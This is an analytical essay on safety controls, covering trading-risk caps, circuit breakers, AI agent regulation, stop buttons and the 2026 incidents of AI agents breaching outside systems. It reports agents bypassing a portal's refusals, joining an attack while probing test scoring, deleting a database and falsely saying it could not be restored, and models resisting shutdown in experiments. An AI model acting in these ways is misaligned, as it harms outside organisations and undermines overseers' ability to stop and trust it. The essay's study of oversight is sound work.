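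| Step | Value of the shares |
|---|---|
| Amount the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Amount in the mistaken order | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

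The trader had looked at a field that normally shows an order's total value. But a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one. The field showed −58,000,000, which was about what the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader may override, and the trader overrode them all at once. The soft block on the order's total value showed no figure because of the missing data. A final window did show the total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

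The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, dividing the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This gave the other controls time to work and probably prevented a much larger loss. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 a.m. and cancelled the order just after 9:10, nearly 14 minutes after it started. Citigroup lost $48 million.

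The people responsible for monitoring were slower. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its members called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market had fallen. A third team's system filtered out most of the warnings, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

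A hard block on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the entire incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but London had none. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order began. Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

British rules already required firms to have effective systems to prevent mistaken orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the firm had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. As with Knight, the regulator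 had a suitable rule but didn't make sure that the firm had set its limit correctly.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a hard block in London on orders totalling more than $4 billion, reduced the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The $4 billion limit would stop a $444 billion order, but it would still allow one almost 70 times as large as the trader intended, so the smaller limits matter too.

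### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt gives people time to find mistakes and lets buyers return, but the prospect of one can also make people sell sooner. If the market has fallen 6% and trading will halt at 7%, somebody who needs cash today has a reason to sell immediately. When enough people do this, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

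*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold for a trading halt, and the market is more likely to reach that threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker. China provided an example in January 2016, when a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, the second time after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended it that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed.

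American experience with market-wide halts has been better. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges run the halts, so they aren't neutral judges, and nobody knows how those days would have gone if trading had continued.

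The evidence on trading pauses in individual shares is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found that pauses in American shares interrupted price trends and helped the market find a more accurate price, but that volatility and trading costs were higher after the pauses. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to the earlier band after a pause, which suggests that many of the sharp moves came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers.

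Limit Up-Limit Down replaced a system of simpler pauses. After the change, large companies' shares had fewer pauses, while other securities had more. The number of cancelled trades, used here as a measure of obvious errors, didn't fall overall. So the price bands are useful for preventing absurd prices, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce the number of mistakes.

### Why a cap works for trading, and where it would not

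Trading has unusual advantages for containing a faulty program. Every order is a digital message that a computer can check before the order takes effect. It comes from a known firm and has to pass through that firm's connection to the exchange. The danger is also fairly easy to measure in money. If the check rejects an order, usually nothing happens, although a firm halfway through a set of linked trades may still have a risky position.

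Most of these controls are unavailable for physical robots. The force limits on a factory arm work somewhat like a cap on exposure, because they limit harm without having to identify the fault. But a moving two-tonne car can't be held at a gateway while a computer checks it, as an order can, and no single number measures the danger of a left turn. A company could still cap how many cars receive a new software version, which would limit how many have the same fault but not the harm each could do.

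A general AI agent acts through digital messages, but these go to email accounts, databases, websites and other programs, often without a shared gateway. The harms also have no common unit of measurement. A firm's $1,000 spending limit, for example, won't stop an agent from deleting a customer's records.

An AI agent that trades shares through a broker has to pass the same checks as any other program, because Rule 15c3-5 applies however a program makes its decisions. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned its members in December 2025 that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their decisions could be hard to trace. It was mostly concerned with supervision inside a firm, where a person's approval may add little protection if it works like Citigroup's pop-up window.

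The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also suggested that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about. A firm's own cap offers limited protection against simultaneous selling, since a hundred firms could each stay within their limits and together cause a crash. Only the price bands and market-wide halts would respond to that, and they act after prices have moved. Trading limits are also poorly suited to detecting algorithms that learn to collude, because no single order has to be unusually large.

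Even a single agent could get around one gateway's protection by trading through several gateways. If it had accounts with ten brokers and each allowed it $50 million of exposure, it could build up $500 million without breaching any broker's limit. American regulators collect order records from all brokers but use them to investigate past trades.

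## Which rules cover software agents, and did they catch the failures of 2026?

Share orders placed by an AI agent must pass a broker's checks, but agents that search the web, edit files or send email usually face no comparable checks. The European Union has binding rules for some uses of AI, but most of those rules won't apply until December 2027 or later. Elsewhere, the guidance written for agents is mostly voluntary.

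In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission. No regulator appears to have been the first to notice any of these intrusions. The intrusions happened while the companies were training or testing their models, and most of the rules apply only once a product is on sale or in use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches many of its duties to high-risk uses. These include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act has no separate high-risk category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. For example, the same agent is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it books a hotel.

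The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify what a log must record about an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to other agents. A company could perhaps comply with a log that shows an agent rejected an applicant but not which document led it to do so. Six months may also be too short. If a false instruction gets into an agent's memory in January and the agent first acts on it in August, the record of where the instruction came from may be gone.

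The Act also requires human oversight. The company that puts a system on the market (the provider) must design it so that a person can understand and overrule its output and interrupt the system. The employer or other organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. But an agent could rank 2,000 applications overnight. A person would need about 67 hours to check them all at two minutes each, so in practice they may check only a small sample.

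The third duty is to report serious incidents. Providers normally report to a national authority, but they report to the EU's AI Office if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The last group includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers don't have to report near misses.

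All of this is binding law, but the omnibus law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. This duty may achieve little on its own, because it concerns high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems, including the logs an investigator would need, take effect more than a year later.

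### Voluntary frameworks and unfinished standards

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Joshi, Finin and colleagues take this as a sign that standards for agents are still being written (*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, so even a finished one might not bind anyone.

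An established regulatory regime can leave agents out, as happened in American banking. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their mathematical models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators still hold each bank responsible for managing such systems, but the guidance doesn't cover how to do this well.

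Singapore has gone further by writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access before they use it, decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but companies are still subject to Singapore's ordinary laws.

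Much of this guidance describes a desired result and leaves the method to companies. For example, Joshi and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, calls for companies to prevent unauthorised actions but doesn't specify how. They propose a program that sits between the agent and everything it can act on. Before each action, the program identifies who is acting, what the action is and which file or system it would affect, then checks this against the company's rules. If no rule allows the action, or if the program itself fails, the action doesn't go ahead.

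This resembles the checks that a broker runs on orders, but it can also attach a duty to a permission. An agent might be allowed to install software only if it then notifies the head of security, and the program would raise an alarm if no notice arrived in time. In preliminary measurements, a prototype took less than 10 milliseconds to check an action, so writing the rules is more likely to be the obstacle than speed. A rule against deleting customer records is easy to check, but an agent that is allowed to visit public websites can do harm through a request that looks much like its harmless ones.

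### Agent IDs and levels of autonomy

Two proposals deal with what happens when an agent harms someone outside the company that runs it. One would give agents IDs, so that a website or another agent could tell whose agent it was dealing with. Joshi and colleagues describe how South and colleagues extend two common login standards so that an agent can present a credential showing that a particular person has delegated a task to it. The system receiving the credential still has to decide which issuers to trust.

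An agent ID would work rather like a car's number plate, which lets police trace a car that has driven past a stopped school bus, if somebody saw it, but doesn't make the car stop. IDs would also be weak at first, because a website that turned away every agent without one would lose many harmless visitors, and a website that let them all in would gain little from the scheme.

The other proposal is to grade agents by autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sets out five levels, modelled on British law for driverless cars, which doesn't hold the person in the car responsible for how it drives itself. At the two lowest levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user is mostly liable for any damage. Responsibility begins to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4, and the developer bears much more of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts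 with hardly any human involvement.

The principle seems fair, because someone who approves each purchase has a chance to stop a bad one, while someone who gives an agent a monthly budget and sees only the bill does not. It would also give developers a reason to build in approval steps and keep good records. Interface suggests compulsory insurance as well, so that victims are paid quickly and the insurer then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

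But an agent's level can change without anyone deciding to change it. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that introduced agents as cautious trials, then gradually removed the confirmation steps until the systems had the powers of a high-risk product but only the supervision of a small experiment. A grade assigned at launch would be badly out of date by then. It therefore makes sense to follow Pustozerova and colleagues' recommendation and record both how much autonomy the designers intended and how much the agent actually had at the time of an incident.

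Both ideas remain proposals, and neither would have done much about the most serious failures of 2026. In those cases the company that developed the agent was also using it, so it was clear who should be liable once people knew what had happened.

### What happened, and who noticed

The first four failures in the table happened during training or tests in 2026. The last, included for comparison, happened during ordinary business use in 2025.

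| What happened | Who noticed | How long until the victim or the authorities knew | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare, June.** An OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal. | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days by the calendar (18 June to 10 September) | Nobody stepped in at the time |
| **Hugging Face, 11–13 July.** About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company. | Hugging Face made it public; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | Hugging Face knew within five days of the start | OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July |
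| **Three organisations, from April.** Anthropic's models breached them during tests. | Anthropic disclosed it | Public on 30 July, three to four months after the first breach | Unclear |
| **Three companies, May.** Google's Gemini entered their systems during a test. | Google disclosed it; who noticed first is unclear | Public by September, about four months later | Unclear |
| **A customer's database, July 2025.** A coding agent made by the company Replit deleted it. | The customer | About a day at most | Nothing stopped the deletion, but the customer restored the data |

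Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers, so an intrusion there could affect many other companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate during a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents that joined the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

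Anthropic attributed its three breaches to misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). There is less information about Google's case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* says it happened during a cybersecurity test and calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's breaches go back to April. By 24 September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

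In the business case, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He reported that it deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. He found the damage quickly because it was his own database and he was working with the agent at the time. The organisations in the other cases didn't know that anyone was running an agent near their systems.

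Five cases can't show how often agents fail, or even whether tests are more dangerous than ordinary use. AI companies record what their models do during tests and can search the records later. A small business might never find out that an agent changed the wrong entry in its accounts, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell the public. Failures in testing may therefore make up a much larger share of the known cases than of all cases.

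### Where the time went in the Medicare case

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which an Australian minister released to parliament in November, make it possible to follow the Medicare case almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in America. (In a single time zone, the gap until the government was told is therefore about 83 days, not 84.)

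The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI's agent viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The team found it in a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI had started that review because of the Hugging Face attack, which was much more visible, and might never have looked otherwise.

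The company then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It said it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

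News of the breach took about 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office: 54 before OpenAI had documented the breach, 29 while OpenAI knew and the government didn't, and nine inside the government. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as the EU does for most serious incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, which would have saved 14 days. Even a one-day deadline would have saved only 28. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had anything to report, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

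Monitoring on this scale is hard. If an automatic check wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms for people to review. Sidhu and colleagues describe this burden as a general problem for AI companies. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such reports depend on an affected person noticing that something is wrong. Services Australia did not notice the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed it.

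### Rules that start when the product is on sale

The AI Act would not have helped even if the Medicare portal had been in Europe. It generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It does cover "testing in real world conditions", and a regulator could argue that a test on the live internet qualifies. But the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system in its intended use, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, so the argument might well fail.

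Research into medical spending wouldn't have counted as a high-risk use even if OpenAI had been selling the agent. The unauthorised access to aggregate statistics probably wasn't a serious incident, because nobody was hurt, nothing was seriously damaged and no essential service stopped. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's reporting duty depends on harm, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that hasn't yet caused any. California's separate reporting law for frontier developers probably wouldn't have covered the breach either, because it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

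There are good reasons to regulate tests more lightly than products. Companies run tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do, and if they had to report every misbehaviour in a test, they might run fewer tests or easier ones. When a model breaks into a dummy server inside a sealed test environment, nobody is hurt and the company learns something valuable.

This argument assumes that a test stays inside its environment, and in all four cases of 2026 it didn't. Agents being tested may also be more dangerous than the ones on sale. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the rules didn't cover the version that most needed supervision.

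California requires companies to get a permit before testing driverless cars on public roads, even if they have never carried a paying passenger, because other people use the roads. OpenAI needed no equivalent permit to give an experimental agent access to the internet, which other people also use. Requiring a permit for every such test would probably be excessive, since companies run huge numbers of them and most agents only read public pages. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into somebody else's system would be much less burdensome. It would apply to both tests and products, regardless of how much harm the agent did, and would exclude misbehaviour that stayed inside a sealed environment.

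OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report them, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. Reporting is still usually voluntary in much of the world. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, found that most jurisdictions did not legally require AI incidents to be reported. The few laws since then mostly cover serious harm.

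### Australia's plan

On 10 November, Albanese announced that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Okaz adds that the regulator would oversee the security of AI systems both during development and after release. If the final law keeps this provision, it would in theory close much of the gap between testing and deployment.

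None of this is binding yet. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to notify the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to put legislation to parliament in 2027. It has not published the full review, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

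The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Australia already prohibits unauthorised access to computers. According to Cyprus Mail, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said policymakers should first consider enforcing such laws. Intent may be the obstacle, because OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and it's unclear whether a program can have criminal intent that a court could attribute to the company.

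HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but this may not have been established. According to the same article, the federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A failure-to-prevent offence would depend on what the company did to control the agent, which is easier to prove than what the agent intended. The offence would still be hard to enforce against a foreign company with no business in Australia.

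### What a report should contain

A reporting deadline is only useful if the report explains what happened, and explaining an agent's failure takes a lot of information. An ordinary AI error may involve one question and one bad answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps over several hours, and the mistake that matters can be an early one that looked harmless. Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts on what investigators would need. Their proposal is mainly for attacks on agents, but they say its description of the agent could also be used when the agent causes the incident, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

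They want companies to keep the agent's messages, its reasoning text, the tools it used, and everything it read from or wrote to its memory. If the agent relied on an outside document, the record should include the version it read, because the document may have changed since. The record should also show whose permissions the agent was using at each step, because deleting a folder with a manager's password is a different problem from bypassing an access control.

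Under the EU's rules, the provider of a system must report serious incidents, and a business that uses the system must tell the provider about any it discovers. This works well for a product with one maker, but less well for an agent that combines one company's model with another's software and a third's tools, because each company may hold only part of the record. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single company can see all the signs of harm, and that the companies that have to monitor the agent may not have access to some information, such as the text a user gave it.

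Incidents are hardest to trace when several agents interact and each does what it was designed to do. A company might have three agents. The first labels files as unused if nobody has opened them for 90 days. The second deletes unused files when it receives a request for more space. The third, which produces reports, runs out of space and sends such a request. The second then deletes last year's invoices just before an audit. There is no faulty agent to recall, and an investigator who tests the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong. The combination caused the loss, and perhaps nobody ever tested it, because agents can choose which other agents to call on during a task.

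To reconstruct even this simple case, the investigator needs the messages between the agents, their permissions, and the order of events, which may be uncertain because the computers' clocks may not match. Reviewing the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, while the EU's usual deadline for a report is 15 days. Investigators can search with software, but they have to know what to search for. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many, and 700 agents joining one attack could reasonably be counted as either.

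More detailed records may contain personal data or trade secrets, and companies that fear exposure may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should store and what it should disclose, and suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of a written narrative. That would protect privacy but make unusual accidents harder to understand, because the most informative detail may not fit any category.

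European aviation offers a precedent for getting people to report. Airlines and pilots have to report certain safety events, but the system removes names from the reports and generally protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. Australia may do something similar for companies. According to HeadTopics, those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Such protection should probably be limited to prompt and complete reports. Otherwise, a company could neglect its monitoring, report whatever came to light and avoid penalties.

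An agent with access to its own logs could also change them, either because an attacker has taken control of it or because its task includes tidying up files. An aircraft's flight recorder mostly doesn't have this weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs that resist tampering, and the simplest precaution is to store them where the agent can't write to them.

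## Does a stop button make an autonomous system safe?

Records that an agent can't alter help investigators after an incident, but somebody has to be able to stop the agent to limit the damage during the incident. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

A stop button prevents harm only if someone or something notices the problem in time, the command reaches the system, the system complies, and the state it stops in is safe. A factory arm behind a fence usually meets all four conditions, but a robotaxi, a drone or an AI agent may not.

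People rarely stop AI systems that are causing harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents. Of the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Some of these probably gave nobody a chance to intervene, since a chatbot's false answer can do harm as soon as someone believes it. Where a stop was possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal authority in cases of false information or economic harm, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents.

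### Noticing in time

Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past him for more than 20 minutes. Some tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them, and the escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. As Perez points out, the danger was obvious and nobody needed permission to press the button.

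A paid supervisor knows that stopping the machine is part of the job, but has trouble staying attentive for long. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

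Mackworth's pointer made a dozen double steps every half-hour, while a good autonomous system might go for weeks without a serious fault. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman and colleagues came closer to that situation by having people watch an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The participants missed most of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but caught most of them when it varied.

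Better automation can therefore make the human backup worse. Suppose a machine fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures, so one goes uncaught every 500 hours. An improved version fails once every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor has come to trust it and misses 60%, so one goes uncaught about every 1,670 hours. The new machine fails a tenth as often, but it is safer only by a factor of a little over three.

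This is a problem for laws that rely on a human overseer. A company can give someone the training and authority that the AI Act requires, but that person may still stop paying attention. A regulator would learn more by asking what share of faults the overseers catch. Companies could measure this by planting harmless faults, much as airport X-ray systems insert pictures of weapons to test baggage screeners. Some failures, like Knight's, happen too fast for any person to catch, and only an automatic limit can stop them.

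### Getting the command through

The emergency stop on a factory machine is a nearby button that interrupts the power through a safety circuit, which doesn't depend on the machine's ordinary program or on a network. A remote stop has to pass through the operator's software, usually a mobile network, and a computer in the machine that may itself be faulty.

A remote stop also takes longer. If the remote operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the connection adds half a second, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour goes about 27 metres before it begins to brake. At 65 miles per hour, it goes 58 metres. The car's own software has to handle anything closer than that.

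An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that robotaxi companies had different standards for delays in remote operation and for the location and qualifications of their remote operators. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. A delay matters less when a remote worker only advises a stationary car on how to get around an obstacle, but a company that relies on remote staff to stop a moving car should be able to state how long that takes.

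If the connection fails, the stop command never arrives. One solution is for the machine to expect a regular signal and stop by itself when the signal ends. Automatic air brakes on trains work in a similar way. They come on when the air pressure drops, so a burst hose stops the train.

The drawback of stopping a machine whenever it loses its signal is that harmless interruptions stop it too. If 1,000 robotaxis each drove 20 hours a day and lost their signal for a few seconds once every 100 hours of driving, the fleet would make 200 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in the middle of junctions. A network failure could stop the whole fleet at once. Letting each car keep driving on its own computer until it can pull over is usually safer, but the car will then also keep driving if its computer is the problem.

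A local stop doesn't have these problems, but someone must be near the machine and able to use its controls. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. The agency would keep the same performance requirements for the brakes, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of their way. Even if they did, those people couldn't manually drive a car that has no steering wheel or pedals.

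Software agents have no single place for a stop button. The company running an agent can end its program, a cloud provider can switch off the computer, and a website can block the account. As Perez argues, stopping the activity at one of these points may leave it running at another. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents.

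The website or database that an agent is using could send it a signal asking it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests this with five agents from three companies and presents the test as the first measurement of its kind for a halt in the middle of a task. Such a signal would help when the victim doesn't know who runs the agent, but it works only if the agent cooperates. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had already found a way around the portal's refusals.

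### Where a stopped machine ends up

A fixed robot arm can lose power safely because its brakes lock the joints when the current stops, but a magnetic gripper would still drop whatever it was holding. The main electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, therefore allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts the power at once, and the other brings the machine to rest before cutting the power.

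A walking robot needs a stop that doesn't cut power immediately, so that it doesn't fall over. It could sit or crouch before switching off, but this takes time and requires working motors and software, which may be what has failed. The draft ISO standard for such robots is on a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which takes part in the group writing the standard.

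A drone has to land to stop safely. If it loses all power 50 metres up, it hits the ground at about 31 metres per second (70 miles per hour), ignoring air resistance. A controlled landing needs enough battery and a clear space below, so the safest response to a stop command over a crowd may be to keep flying for another minute.

A robotaxi can stop on most streets without much danger, but stopping is dangerous when it blocks an ambulance. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, and that San Francisco's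 fire chief has complained about cars freezing at fire stations.

The letter says emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and calls the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency, which makes it harder for a company to treat each blocked ambulance as bad luck. But the letter doesn't order any cars off the road or set a date for a repair. It announces meetings with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and threatens enforcement against companies that don't address significant safety concerns. NHTSA has also started drafting federal safety guidance for developers, the first major guidance of this kind since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

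Zoox, a robotaxi company, had run into this problem on 20 June. One of its cars, which was empty, drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and the emergency crew then placed cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 vehicles with the software. Zoox released a repair on 15 July, 25 days after the incident, and until then took steps to keep its cars away from fires.

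Stopping makes sense when a car can't see, but here it left the car in the emergency crew's way. Getting it out required a working connection and a remote worker who understood the situation. A robotaxi therefore needs a reliable way to leave as well as to stop. Sometimes moving is also the wrong choice, as when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

Zoox reported the event to NHTSA within five days, although its account mentions no collision or injury. It had to report under a programme that exempts some automated vehicles from federal design standards. NHTSA's general crash-reporting order probably wouldn't have covered the incident. Reporting near misses like this can be useful, since a single event with no reported injuries led to a recall of the whole fleet. But the cause field on the recall form is blank, as it was for Waymo's closed-lane recall, which makes it harder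 for outsiders to judge the repair.

Stopping software can also leave a task half done. An agent that stops while moving a company's files may leave some in the old folder and some in the new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that whoever controls the agent's computing environment should halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects. Some effects can't be reversed, such as an email already sent or data already published. The paper also recommends milder interventions, such as slowing or pausing an agent, before ending it completely.

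A stop can also affect people who did nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. When the evidence is weak, officials may hesitate to order a stop that affects everyone, even if a narrower restriction would be justified.

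### Whether the system complies

A factory arm cannot keep running when a circuit cuts its power. But a language-model agent may receive a stop command as text, along with its original task and everything it has read since. In that case, whether it stops depends partly on how the model interprets the command.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

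An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

These results don't show that the models wanted to survive, because their original instructions were to finish the problems and shutdown would have prevented that. A team at Google DeepMind removed the ambiguity by also telling three leading models how to comply with shutdown, which was to ask for the next problem as usual. None of the models then resisted, even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had a strong drive to preserve themselves, that threat should have caused some resistance.

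Thorstad also points out that the original study used a single task in which the models could do no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He concludes that the study provides little evidence about whether a future system would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. That seems right, but ambiguous instructions are still dangerous. Users often give agents incomplete instructions, and an agent that deletes files because it misunderstood "stop" does the same damage as one that refused. The cause mainly affects how to fix the problem, since clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but might not work on a system with a persistent goal of its own.

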